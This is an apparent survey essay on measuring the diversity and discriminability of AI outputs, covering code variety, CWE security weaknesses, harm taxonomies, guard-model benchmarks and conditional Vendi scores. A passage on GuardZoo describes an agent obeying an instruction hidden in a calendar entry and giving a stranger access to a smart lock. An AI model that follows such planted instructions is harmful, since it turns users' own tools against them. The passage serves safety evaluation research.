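Text diversity measures such as distinct n-grams would count the new variable names as diversity, even though they don't change how the program works. Comparing syntax trees, which represent programs by their grammatical structure, avoids this if the names are first replaced with standard ones. Shypula and colleagues cut the trees of two programs into small subtrees and divide the number of distinct subtrees by the total. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) adapts this measure to show that splitting a prompt into tokens in unusual ways can also produce correct programs with different structures.

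None of these measures directly identifies the method a program uses. Chon and colleagues tried to do so by having GPT-4 rate the similarity of two programs from 1 to 5, telling it to give the algorithm and logic more weight than details such as comments. On 100 pairs of programs, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with those of 15 computer science graduate students, compared with 0.55 for a detector of copied code and 0.52 for embeddings. The students received no scoring guidelines, so some of the remaining disagreement may reflect different ideas of similarity.

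The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. On the hardest problems, at a temperature of 0.2, CodeLlama-Python 13B's programs were more alike than StarCoder2 15B's according to both the copy detector and the embeddings, but less alike according to GPT-4 (21.5% against 32.6%).

Chon and colleagues found that a model's correct programs resembled each other more than its programs did overall. This held for every model they tested on HumanEval, a set of basic Python exercises, with ten programs for each of 50 problems. On the harder APPS problems, the one model they examined this way tended to show the opposite. Basic exercises often have one obvious solution, and the models had probably seen similar ones in training, so the HumanEval result may reflect how easy the problems are more than how correct programs behave in general.

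Training can change how similar a model's correct programs are. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) fine-tuned a model on sets of solutions that the model had written one after another, with the earlier ones in view. On an extended version of HumanEval, the average distance between the syntax trees of its passing programs rose from 0.072 to 0.264, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also solved more problems than before when it had several attempts. The training solutions had an average distance of 0.403, so the model had learned only part of their variety.

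### Human solutions as a reference set

Jangra and Muresan provide what the other studies lack, a large reference set. They collected C++ solutions to 7,623 competition problems, with a median of 25 human solutions per problem, and compared them with programs from 24 models on 1,000 of the problems. To measure variety, they trained an embedding model on pairs of programs that AI judges had labelled, and then computed the Vendi score:

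Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ_i log λ_i )

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the n programs, scaled to add up to 1. The score is the effective number of different programs. If half the programs are copies of one solution and the rest are copies of an entirely dissimilar one, two eigenvalues are 1/2, the others are 0, and the score is 2.

Human solutions scored 14.27 for diversity. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84 from 50 attempts per problem, which is 34% of the human figure (the abstract gives about 31%). When Jangra and Muresan repeatedly asked Gemma 4 31B for a solution unlike its earlier ones, it reached 70.5% of human diversity. For this comparison, they used 25 correct solutions per problem from the model and 25 from people, on the 412 problems where both had that many.

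The human score of 14 from around 25 solutions is hard to believe, because it would mean that more than half of the competitors had found their own algorithm, which is unlikely for most competition problems. The embedding model probably counts some differences in coding style as differences in method. Given one pair of programs that a panel of six AI judges considered similar and one pair they considered different, it would rate the first pair as more similar only 73% of the time. The human solutions also come from many people with different habits, while each model's solutions come from a single source. One programmer asked to solve the same problem 25 times might not score much higher than Gemma.

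Another test in the paper depends less on style. For each problem, Jangra and Muresan chose two human solutions with different approaches and checked whether ten programs from a model included both. An AI judge labelled the approaches using a list of 13 broad paradigms, 64 techniques and 22 data structures. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B:

| What differs between the two human solutions | Ordinary sampling | Asked for something new each time | Told both approaches | Ten other human solutions |
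|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 28.2% | 60.8% | 46.6% | 70.0% |
| Technique | 21.8% | 37.9% | 40.9% | 59.0% |
| Data structure | 10.0% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 79.6% |

With the right prompt, Gemma came fairly close to people on paradigms but remained far behind on data structures. Ordinary sampling shows much less variety than the model can produce.

Adding models increased diversity less than changing the prompt did. A pool of programs from all 24 models scored 6.69 on the Vendi scale, while Gemma alone reached 8.83 when asked for new solutions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also found that programs from different models vary more than programs from one model, but mostly in superficial ways. It still recommends combining models, because different prompting strategies alone had not produced enough variety in its tests. The two studies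 used different prompts, and directly asking a model to avoid earlier solutions may produce more variety than the strategies in that paper.

Jangra and Muresan also measured something very close to discriminability, treating the requested approach as the class. A model's programs matched the request 93.8% of the time when they asked for the approach it already preferred, but only 34.7% of the time when they asked for the other one, though this was still more than double the 15.4% without a request. A high average could therefore hide a model's inability to produce the less familiar classes, which is a good reason to publish the score for each class, as the AC-GAN scores allow.

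### Recognising a security weakness

A security weakness, like an algorithm, is a property of the code itself. Suppose a program looks up a customer by taking the name a visitor types and pasting it into a database command. This works for every ordinary name, but a visitor who types a fragment of a database command instead may be able to read every customer's record. Tests that use only ordinary names will never reveal this weakness, called SQL injection, so a program can have a perfect score for its task and still contain it.

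The usual source of classes is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue run by the non-profit organisation MITRE. SQL injection is entry CWE-89. Evaluators can write programming requests in which a particular weakness would be a natural mistake, such as a request for a customer search page. The request determines which entry they are looking for, and a recogniser then decides whether each program contains it. There are three main options:

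- A static analyser reads the code without running it and looks for risky patterns, such as text that travels from a visitor to a database command. It is cheap and repeatable, but it may miss a path through an unfamiliar library, or raise a false alarm because it does not recognise a safety check.
- A test exploit attacks the running program. A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed one shows only that this particular attack did not work.
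- A human reviewer can consider the purpose of the code and its surroundings, but is slow and may overlook things.

These recognisers can give very different rates for the same programs. Suppose an analyser flags 30 of 100 programs, an exploit succeeds against 12, and 10 programs are in both groups. The rate is 30% by the analyser, 12% by the exploit, 32% if either is enough and 10% if both must agree. Reviewers should read the 32 programs that at least one method flagged and a random sample of the other 68. The sample can reveal weaknesses that both methods missed, and it is needed to estimate the miss rate for the error correction.

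An AI judge could act as a fourth recogniser, but the work on algorithms suggests some caution. Jangra and Muresan found that AI judges were fairly consistent about which pairs of programs were more alike, but drew the line between "similar" and "different" in different places. AI judges of security weaknesses might also differ on borderline code, and where a judge draws the line changes the reported rate.

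A program that never contacts a database cannot contain SQL injection, so a model can lower its rate of SQL injection by writing code that doesn't work. If 40 of 100 programs do their task, and 20 of these but none of the others contain the weakness, the rate is 20% of all programs but 50% of the working ones. An audit should report both figures, along with the share of programs that work. This combines the two meanings of "class", because tests show whether the program does its task and another recogniser checks for the weakness.

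### Why CWE entries are unlike ImageNet classes

CWE entries are nested, whereas ImageNet's 1000 labels are all at one level and the accuracy score accepts exactly one of them per image. SQL injection (CWE-89) belongs to a broader entry for flaws in database queries (CWE-943), which belongs to a still broader one for injection in general (CWE-74). Suppose 100 programs all contain SQL injection, and an analyser labels 60 of them CWE-89 and the rest CWE-74. If only an exact match counts, discriminability is 60%, although the analyser has found the problem in every program. An auditor has to decide in advance whether a broader or narrower entry counts as a match.

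A program can also have several weaknesses. The customer search page might contain both an SQL injection flaw and a database password written into the code. A single best label, as Inception gives, would leave out one of them, so the recogniser needs a separate yes-or-no output for each entry. The rates for different entries can then add up to more than 100%, as with overlapping harm categories in text.

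Some weaknesses exist only in a larger system. A function that deletes an account without checking who requested it may be safe if every route to it passes through a permission check elsewhere. But if another programmer connects it directly to a public web page, anyone can delete accounts, a weakness classified as CWE-862, missing authorization. A picture contains everything needed to judge whether it shows a zebra, but no recogniser can judge from the function alone whether this weakness is present. Evaluators can supply a complete application around the generated code, but the result then partly depends on the application they choose.

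With these choices made, a discriminability score for a weakness type would show how often a particular recogniser finds that weakness in a model's programs, for particular requests and settings. Human programs written for the same requests would be a useful reference set because they would show whether the model is worse than the programmers it might replace. The comparison is fair only if the recogniser makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sets.

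The score would not measure how serious the weaknesses are, or whether an attacker could reach them in a finished product. Even a rate of zero for SQL injection wouldn't show that the programs are secure, since the model may make other mistakes. If the requests deliberately invite the weakness, the rate is a poor guide to how often it appears in everyday use, where most requests may have nothing to do with databases.

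The diversity score can also mislead if it is computed on whole programs. Two customer search pages might share almost no code except the line that pastes a name into a database command. Their diversity score would be high, although they have the same flaw and one rule in a code checker might catch both. To find out how broad the failure is, an auditor should compare only the code that creates the weakness, such as the path from the visitor's input to the database.

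## Where does the assumption of a shared set of classes fail?

Both scores depend on a taxonomy, which is a list of classes and their definitions. The definition of hate speech, for example, may differ among the auditor who requests it, the guard model that checks the replies and the people who labelled the reference set. If so, a discriminability of 60% could mean that the audited model often refused, or only that the definitions differ.

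AC-GAN nearly avoided this problem because its generators, the Inception classifier and the reference images all relied on ImageNet's labels. At every step, "zebra" meant whatever ImageNet's annotators had accepted as a zebra.

### How good are ImageNet's labels?

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), a review of relabelling studies, reports an estimated label error rate of about 20% in the validation set, which researchers use for testing. The review also describes copies of the same image with different labels.

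Some of the errors come from how ImageNet's creators collected labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that annotators checked one proposed label at a time without knowing the other classes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) gives the example of someone who has only "passenger car" in mind and may accept it for a picture that fits "school bus" much better. The same paper found a handful of class pairs that are essentially duplicates, because nobody could tell their images apart.

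ImageNet's single labels also work only if no image belongs to two classes, but a picture of a race car usually shows a car wheel, which is another class. For *Confident Learning* (2019), people checked 500 training labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. In 58% of cases they found a wrong label, an image with several classes or a problem with the class definitions. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) merged classes that overlap or contain one another before counting classifiers' remaining mistakes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (August 2026) presented new labels for the validation set and showed that the old errors had spread to test sets derived from it.

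These faults did limited damage to AC-GAN's scores because the generator, the classifier and the reference images shared them. If two classes are duplicates, for example, Inception can do no better than chance at separating them, so about half of the images would count as wrong, whether they were real or perfectly generated. Comparing the generated images with the reference set would therefore show that the errors didn't come from the generator. In a safety audit, the requests, the recogniser and the reference set often come from different organisations, so their errors don't cancel out in this way.

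### Different lists of harms

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 20 datasets that cover Hausa, Swahili or French and found at least ten non-equivalent labelling schemes. One dataset sorts posts into hateful, abusive and neutral, and another only into offensive and not offensive. Others rate toxicity on eight dimensions, list ten kinds of behaviour that attackers try to provoke, or arrange hazards in a hierarchy of twelve categories.

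To compare the datasets, Onuoha and colleagues mapped all the labels onto six categories, which they describe as a documented judgment, not a measurement. For instance, they recorded the "offensive" label in one Hausa dataset under both hate speech and harassment because it covers both.

Guard models differ in the same way. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, introduced RabakBench, which tests guard systems on Singlish (Singapore's variety of English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Its six categories are hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. Of the 13 systems in the test, 11 had category lists of their own, which the researchers had to match to these six. WildGuard reports only whether a prompt is harmful, and gpt-oss-safeguard can read RabakBench's definitions directly. Some of the matches show how much judgment this took:

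| Guard system | Its own label | RabakBench category |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Hate | Hate |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate | Hate or insults |
| Perspective API | Profanity | Insults |
| Llama Guard 3 | Defamation | Insults |
| Llama Guard 3 | Privacy | None |
| Qwen3Guard | Unethical acts | Discriminatory remarks, insults or socially unacceptable conduct |

Swearing at a broken printer is profanity but insults nobody, and a defamatory rumour can be polite. The two "hate" labels are an even clearer problem. If a model writes 100 insults on request and Azure's system labels them all "hate", the discriminability of the insult class is 100% under the mapping in the table, but 0% under a mapping that takes Azure's label literally.

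Local law can also change the boundary between classes. RabakBench bases its hate category on traits that Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines protect. Sexuality is not among them, so the labelling instructions classify attacks on a person's sexuality as insults. An auditor in another country might well count the same text as hate speech.

Chua and colleagues acknowledge that their mapping is imprecise, so they mainly compare whether each system flags a text at all. That comparison is more robust, but it loses the useful part of the AC-GAN score, which is checking whether each output belongs to the class requested. If "unsafe" is the only class, a model that writes threats when asked for insults gets a perfect score.

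### Disputed membership

People and models can also use the same list of classes and still disagree about what belongs in each one. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined samples from nine safety datasets into GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations with a single list of 15 harm categories. Three AI models from different companies relabelled every conversation. They agreed fully on 20,133, or 62%, and human annotators decided the remaining 12,327.

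All three models had to assign exactly the same categories to an unsafe conversation to count as agreeing, so a disagreement about one minor category sent it to a human annotator. The 38% therefore overstates how often the models disagreed about whether a conversation was harmful. On the other hand, all three models can make the same mistake, and the annotators would not have caught it because they judged only the disputed conversations.

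A guard model's developer may also dispute the benchmark labels that the model contradicts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on its own guard model, describes a review of 1,420 such cases. The reviewers judged the benchmark wrong in 731 cases and the model wrong in 648, and left 41 undecided. They decided that 77% of the harmful prompts the model had supposedly missed were harmless, including a request for a joke about men, but they judged the benchmark wrong in only 3% of the false alarms. With the corrected labels, the miss rate of the model's smaller version fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

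The published examples are persuasive, but the reviewers applied the company's own rules, which it had also used to generate the model's training data. The review is therefore better evidence that the company's and the benchmark's policies set different boundaries than that the benchmark is wrong. It also covered only cases where the model and the benchmark disagreed. Where the two agreed, the company's rules might sometimes have given a different verdict, and correcting those cases would have raised the model's error rate.

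Local usage also causes disputes. Singlish speakers commonly express frustration with a remark about jumping onto the train tracks. Chua and colleagues' annotators recognised the remark as frustration, but most of the guard systems flagged it as serious self-harm.

Onuoha and colleagues argue that low agreement between annotators often reflects a poor taxonomy. Their main example is a set of Kenyan social media passages that local fact-checkers sorted into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech. Agreement was only 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The fact-checkers knew the local context well, so the categories are a plausible cause of the disagreement.

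But the audit also contains evidence that the categories explain only part of the disagreement. The AfriHate dataset uses the same labels in several languages, yet agreement among its annotators was 0.75 in Hausa and 0.55 in Swahili. Differences in the posts or the annotators must account for at least part of that gap, so an auditor who finds low agreement should check both before rewriting the definitions. Until the cause is clear, a low discriminability score for a class with low agreement is weak evidence about the model, because one annotator may reject an output that another considers a perfect example.

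### Outputs with several harms

Harm categories overlap much more than most of ImageNet's classes do. In GuardZoo, 5,776 of the 16,423 unsafe conversations (35.17%) belong to two or more categories. The overlap would have been larger with the original labels, because Mo and colleagues merged categories that often occur together, such as hate speech and discrimination, before this count.

In one GuardZoo conversation, a user asks an AI agent with access to their calendar and smart lock for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to give another person permanent access to the lock, and the agent obeys it. GuardZoo files this conversation under agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour.

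A single best label is not enough for overlapping conversations, just as it is not enough for programs that contain several weaknesses. If every overlapping conversation had exactly two categories and the recogniser always output one of them at random, every label would be correct, but only 65% + 35%/2, or about 82%, would match the requested category. Separate yes-or-no answers for each category avoid this ceiling, but the class scores are then no longer independent, since one unusual text can affect the diversity of three classes at once.

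Some of the overlap arises because the labels answer different questions. "Cyberattack" describes what happened, while "agent safety" describes what kind of system was involved. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) separate such questions in *ATBench*, a set of 1,000 synthetic records of AI agents using software tools, 497 of them unsafe. Each unsafe record has one label on each of three axes:

- The source of the risk, with 8 categories, such as an instruction hidden in a web page.
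- The way the agent failed, with 14 categories, such as acting without confirmation.
- The resulting harm, with 10 categories, such as financial loss.

On these axes, the smart-lock incident would probably count as a hidden instruction, an unconfirmed action and harm to security, so auditors would no longer have to choose just one of the three labels.

A single list would need 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 classes to hold the same information, more than twice the number of unsafe records. No auditor could estimate a diversity score for so many classes, so in practice they would score each axis separately. A discriminability of 80% is then ambiguous unless the auditor names the axis, because the same failures could have very similar sources but cause very different harms.

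Separate axes make labels clearer, but people still disagree about which labels apply. Three graduate students who labelled 50 of the unsafe records matched the final labels 84.7% of the time on the source and on the harm, but only 67.3% of the time on the type of failure. If these matches were independent, a student would match all three labels for about 48% of the records. Li and colleagues allow only one label per axis and acknowledge that this can miss valid readings when a failure has several causes.

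AI models did much worse than the students. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, correctly classified 73.7% of the records as safe or unsafe but identified the type of failure in only 13.5% of the unsafe ones. Guessing randomly among the 14 types would be right about 7% of the time. The best score for identifying the type, 16.5%, came from a small model that its developers had trained on agent records. An auditor could have used any of the better models to estimate how often agents fail, but not to sort the failures into these classes.

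### Classes that are missing in some languages

A category can appear on everyone's list but have no examples in the language of the audit. Onuoha and colleagues looked for data on each of their six categories and noted whether people had written it in the language itself ("native"), whether they had translated it, or whether native speakers had adjusted a translation to their culture ("adapted").

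| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Partly native | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

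An auditor can still ask a model for self-harm content in Hausa and have an AI judge label the replies. But without a reference set, the auditor can't measure the judge's error rates or correct for them.

Translated examples only partly fill the gap. People often talk about self-harm and sex indirectly, in idioms that differ between languages, and a translation from English will not contain Hausa idioms. A judge that performs well on translated examples may still miss what a Hausa speaker would write.

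The amount of data available in a language does not fully explain the gaps. Swahili has native data on misinformation because researchers collected posts about an election, while the audit found none for French. Onuoha and colleagues examined a limited set of resources, and one person made the initial assessment for each language in each dataset, so a few cells in the table may be wrong. Even so, an average over the available classes would cover different harms in each language. An audit should report empty cells as "not measured" and compare languages only on the classes they share.

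### A test of guard models

Mo and colleagues used GuardZoo to test whether guard models can name the kind of harm as well as detect it, which a recogniser must do for the discriminability score. They tested nine models from the Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma families as released, then retrained eight of them on GuardZoo's labels. They also kept two of the nine source datasets out of the training and tested four of the retrained models on them.

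The main measure was F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For a single category,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of samples the model correctly assigns to the category, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN the number it misses. Suppose 100 conversations involve cyberattacks, and a model labels 80 conversations as involving cyberattacks, 60 of them correctly. Then TP is 60, FP is 20 and FN is 40, so F1 is 120/180, or 67%.

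Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the 15 categories. Micro F1 adds up the counts from all categories before applying the formula, so common categories dominate it. The difference matters in GuardZoo, where 2,259 conversations belong only to the category for hate speech, discrimination and harassment, and 70 belong only to child abuse. Both scores use only the conversations that are actually unsafe.

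| Guard models | Accuracy, safe or unsafe | Macro F1 for categories | Micro F1 for categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 45–77% | 1–41% | 4–49% |
| Retrained, familiar sources | 87–89% | 63–71% | 70–72% |
| Retrained, held-out sources | 81–85% | 19–29% | 23–46% |

The published accuracy and F1 scores together imply that about 60% of the samples from familiar sources are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would therefore be right about 60% of the time, and two of the nine released models scored below this baseline.

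#### Did the labels match?

The category scores in the first row are very low, partly because a guard model can only use the labels it has. Llama Guard 3 has no label for agent safety or mental health crises, two of GuardZoo's 15 categories. If a model's labels correspond to only nine of the 15, its macro F1 can't exceed 60%, even if it makes no mistakes on those nine.

Mo and colleagues don't explain how they converted each model's own labels into GuardZoo's 15 categories, and the results suggest that the conversion affected some models more than others. ShieldGemma has four harm types. If each had counted towards one GuardZoo category, its macro F1 could not have exceeded 4/15, or 27%, but the nine-billion-parameter version reached 41%. Either one label counted towards several categories, or the model had received GuardZoo's definitions. Llama Guard 3 8B scored only 4%, although it was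 70% accurate at separating safe from unsafe. That score more likely reflects mismatched labels than an inability to distinguish hate speech from advice about weapons.

Mo and colleagues also attribute the low scores to the difficulty of adapting existing guard models to a new taxonomy. The first row therefore shows that an auditor can't apply a guard model's labels to another taxonomy, but not how well the models distinguish harms under their own definitions. To measure that, the researchers would need to publish the mapping and score each model only on the categories it has.

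The second row supports this reading. Even the weakest model reached a macro F1 of 63% after retraining, so the categories are fairly learnable.

#### Why did the scores fall on new sources?

Mismatched labels can't explain the drop in the third row, because the retrained models had all learned GuardZoo's categories. The seemingly small change in accuracy is misleading, because the published scores imply that at least 76% of the held-out samples are safe. Always answering "safe" would therefore have been almost as accurate as some of the models.

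Much of the drop came from failures to detect any harm. For the retrained Qwen3Guard 8B, the F1 for detecting unsafe samples fell from 91% to 37%, and the figures imply that it identified at most about a third of them. A model assigns no harm category to a conversation it labels safe, so the low category scores don't necessarily mean that it misclassified one harm as another.

Macro F1 may also exaggerate the drop. The held-out sources are a collection of chatbot conversations and a moderation dataset, so they may contain few or no examples of agent safety. A category without examples could count as zero and lower the average. Micro F1 doesn't have this weakness, and it also fell, from about 71% to between 23% and 46% for the same four models, so the decline is real, though its size depends on the measure.

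Mo and colleagues' solution sends each conversation to one or more of five specialised guard models. Its best macro F1 was 71% on familiar sources and 31% on held-out ones, only slightly above the best single models. A good score on a benchmark's own categories is therefore weak evidence that a recogniser will work on a new target model's outputs.

### How the size of a class affects both scores

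Taxonomies also differ in how finely they divide harm. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, earlier open guard models have roughly 9 to 14 categories, while its own rules distinguish 2,940 subcategories. This difference alone can change both AC-GAN scores.

In a hypothetical audit with separate classes for phishing emails and fake invoices, a model writes 100 texts for each class. The recogniser assigns 70% of the texts in each class to the right class and 30% to the other. On average, two texts from the same class are 0.2 apart, and two from different classes are 0.6 apart.

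A second auditor uses a coarser list and puts all 200 texts in one class called "fraud". The recogniser's confusion between phishing and invoices no longer matters, so discriminability is 100%. The merged class contains 2 × 4,950 = 9,900 pairs of texts from the same original class and 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs from different ones. The average distance is therefore

(9,900 × 0.2 + 10,000 × 0.6) / 19,900 ≈ 0.40

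| Score | Two classes | One merged class |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminability | 70% | 100% |
| Average distance within a class | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Both scores rose, although no text changed. With ten such classes instead of two, merging would raise the average distance to about 0.56.

If the texts are test cases for another model, the second audit makes their generator look better, but if they are a target model's replies to harmful requests, it makes that model look worse, because the model seems to fail more often and in more varied ways. In this example, the coarse list gives a better estimate of how often the model is harmful, because every text is some kind of fraud. The fine list is more useful to a developer who wants to know which kinds of fraud the model will write.

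An auditor can still compare two systems, or a system with a reference set, by scoring both with the same list of classes. If Odena and colleagues had merged all of ImageNet's dog breeds into one class, the scores for both AC-GAN's images and real photographs would have changed.

Audits that used different lists are harder to reconcile. Auditors can help by publishing how often the recogniser assigned texts from each requested class to every other class, along with the average distances within and between classes. Readers can then merge classes and recalculate both scores for a coarser list, but they can't split a class, because averages for "fraud" don't show which texts were invoices.

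This favours starting with a fine-grained list, but a list can be too fine. With 2,940 classes and 100 outputs per class, an auditor would need 294,000 outputs, and people would probably disagree more often about which of two neighbouring classes a text belongs to. Where classes are nested, as in the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses, the auditor can collect labels at the lower level and report scores at the higher one.

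### Would a common standard help?

One response to all these problems is for the field to agree on a list of classes. The leading candidate is the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, uses this taxonomy and defines 12 hazards, including violent crimes, hate speech, privacy violations and defamation. The guard models Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard already label text with it.

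If auditors, guard models and reference sets all used the taxonomy, safety audits would have a shared set of classes, much as AC-GAN did with ImageNet. Nobody would need to map one list onto another, and two audits would at least divide harm into equally fine categories. A shared list also reveals gaps in the data. When Abdelnasser and colleagues compared six existing Arabic datasets with the taxonomy, they found that none covered the sexual exploitation of children and only one covered sex-related crimes.

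However, adoption is incomplete, and researchers still have to convert older data. One of the six datasets, X-Safety, mixes kinds of harm with styles of attack, so ten of its 14 categories ended up under "Others". For another source, the researchers moved prompts about "politically sensitive topics" to defamation after reading them. That may have been right for those prompts, but defamation requires a false statement about a person, and much political content contains none. Two datasets that both use the label "defamation" may therefore contain different material.

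The researchers also left out one of the 12 hazards, specialised advice, which covers harmful or unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. Under the MLCommons guidelines, such advice can count as safe if it tells the user to consult a professional, and automated guard models could not judge this reliably. Leaving the hazard out made the remaining results more consistent, but it also means that a model that gives reckless medical advice could get a perfect score.

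Even if two guard models agreed on every label, the taxonomy might not cover the risks that matter. Its 12 definitions all concern what a model's response contains, encourages or makes possible. In the GuardZoo example, the harm came from the agent's action, which was to open a smart lock to a stranger. Both guard models could overlook this incident.

The language audit contains a similar case. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed Swahili material to an international test of whether agents commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Onuoha and colleagues consider the work careful, but its categories don't match any of their six. An audit limited to those six would miss fraud and leaks, and a reader who saw only the Kenyan test might wrongly conclude that Swahili speakers were also safe from hate speech and self-harm content.

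Neither discriminability nor diversity can reveal a missing class, because the auditor requests only listed classes. Finding one requires evidence from other sources, such as incident reports, user complaints or a random sample of real conversations. Reviewers can sort this material with the standard list and describe in their own words whatever doesn't fit. If 30 of 200 harmful conversations fit no class, the list misses 15% of them, no matter how well the guard models agree on the other 170.

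## Can the scores be computed without a fixed set of classes?

Chatbot users write requests in their own words, and many of these requests fit no class on an auditor's list. The auditor can still check whether similar requests lead to varied answers, if there is a way to measure how similar two requests or two answers are. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2026) develops scores of this kind for images, video and text. Auditors who want to keep classes can instead look for them in the outputs afterwards, or use a recogniser that accepts each auditor's own definitions.

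### The effective number of outputs

The calculation starts from a similarity matrix K, a table with one row and one column for each of n outputs. K_ij is the similarity of outputs i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The Vendi score, which Jangra and Muresan used for programs, is computed from the eigenvalues λ of K/n and measures the effective number of distinct outputs. For example, the score is 1 for four copies of one text and 4 for four unrelated texts.

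The RKE score (short for Rényi kernel entropy) gives the same values in these cases but is easier to calculate:

RKE = 1 / Σ λ² = n² / Σ K_ij²

RKE is 1 divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs, including each output's pair with itself. It is therefore closely related to AC-GAN's diversity score, the average similarity of random pairs, but a higher RKE means more variety. Vendi and RKE differ when outputs are partly alike. For example, two outputs with a similarity of 0.5 have an RKE of 4/2.5 = 1.6 and a Vendi score of about 1.75.

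Neither score accounts for the prompts. If a model has one fixed answer to each of 100 unrelated prompts, and the answers are also unrelated, both scores are 100, even though repeating a prompt always produces the same answer.

### Separating the prompt from the model

Jalali and colleagues add a second similarity matrix, T, for the prompts. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry gives a joint matrix J, whose entries are high only where both the prompts and the outputs are alike. If H is the entropy −Σ λ log λ of a matrix after division by n, then

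conditional Vendi = exp( H(J) − H(T) )

information Vendi = exp( H(K) + H(T) − H(J) )

The product of these two factors is the ordinary Vendi score. The conditional factor measures how varied the outputs are for similar prompts, and the information factor measures how strongly the outputs depend on the prompt. The Inception Score splits into a similar product, but it needs a classifier with a fixed list of labels.

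The RKE score splits in the same way, and its factors need only sums of squares:

conditional RKE = Σ T_ij² / Σ (K_ij T_ij)²

information RKE = n² Σ (K_ij T_ij)² / ( Σ K_ij² × Σ T_ij² )

Suppose an auditor runs two unrelated prompts twice each, which gives four outputs. T has a 1 for each of the eight pairs that share a prompt and a 0 elsewhere, so its sum of squares is 8. Matching letters stand for identical outputs and different letters for completely different ones.

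| Outputs for prompt 1; prompt 2 | Σ K² | Σ (KT)² | Conditional RKE | Information RKE | Total RKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B; C, D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A, A; B, B | 8 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B; A, B | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The model in the second row has collapsed to a single output per prompt, while the model in the third row varies its outputs but ignores the prompt. Both have the same total RKE, so only the two factors distinguish them.

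The prompts in this example work like class labels, because any two are either identical or completely different. Conditional RKE is 1 divided by a weighted average of the squared similarity between outputs, where each pair's weight is the squared similarity of its prompts. With these prompts, only pairs from the same class count, as in AC-GAN's diversity score. Ordinary prompts can be partly similar, so a request for a limerick about cats and one for a poem about kittens might count as mostly the same class.

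Jalali and colleagues prove that if the prompts form tight, well-separated groups, their scores are close to an average over the groups. The average is a geometric mean for Vendi (in a simplified version described below) and a harmonic mean for RKE with groups of equal size. Suppose nine classes each have an effective number of 9 and a tenth has collapsed to 1. The ordinary average is 8.2, the geometric mean about 7.2 and the harmonic mean 5. Conditional RKE therefore reacts more strongly than Vendi to a single collapsed class, but an auditor still has to score groups of prompts separately to find which one collapsed.

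Scoring prompts separately by subject can reveal large differences in diversity. For the image generator PixArt-α, conditional Vendi was 82.8 for prompts about dogs and 21.3 for prompts about aeroplanes, while conditional RKE was 6.35 for dogs and 3.07 for aeroplanes. Dogs were therefore about four times as varied as aeroplanes by Vendi but about twice as varied by RKE, so these effective numbers are not literal counts of different pictures.

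No prompt has to appear more than once, which is useful for audits. A log of real conversations rarely contains the same request many times, but it may contain many similar ones.

### What is lost without a recogniser

Like the between-class part of the Inception Score, the information factor measures whether different prompts lead to distinguishable outputs, not whether those outputs are correct. A model that swaps cats and dogs scores the same on both factors as one that gets every request right. The information factor can still detect a loose connection between prompt and image. In one test, information Vendi fell as Jalali and colleagues replaced more and more generated images with random ones.

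The loss is more serious for a target model, since the calculation doesn't distinguish a harmful reply from a harmless one. A model that gives tailored instructions for every dangerous request could score the same as one that writes a tailored refusal to each. Conditional RKE can help show whether the model gives nearly the same reply to everyone with a similar request, or whether a test-case generator adds any variety beyond that of its instructions. Measuring the rate of harm still requires a recogniser.

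The class list has also not entirely disappeared, because the similarity measure decides which prompts belong together. Jalali and colleagues often use a Gaussian formula, where d is the distance between two prompts' embeddings:

T_ij = exp( −d² / 2σ² )

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For two prompts 0.8 apart, the similarity is 0.61 if σ is 0.8 but practically zero if σ is 0.1. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.8 as the range of suitable bandwidths for text, so the same two prompts could count as similar or completely dissimilar depending on which σ in that range is used.

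The conditional score isn't useful when σ is very large or very small. With a very large σ, all prompts count as the same, so the conditional score equals the total. With a very small σ, only identical prompts count as similar, so if each prompt appears once, every model gets a conditional score of 1. (The paper's appendix associates scoring each prompt separately with a large σ, but the formula implies a small one.) Jalali and colleagues choose the smallest σ that keeps the score stable across repeated evaluations. This rule is statistically sensible, but it doesn't ensure that prompts grouped together are requests for the same thing.

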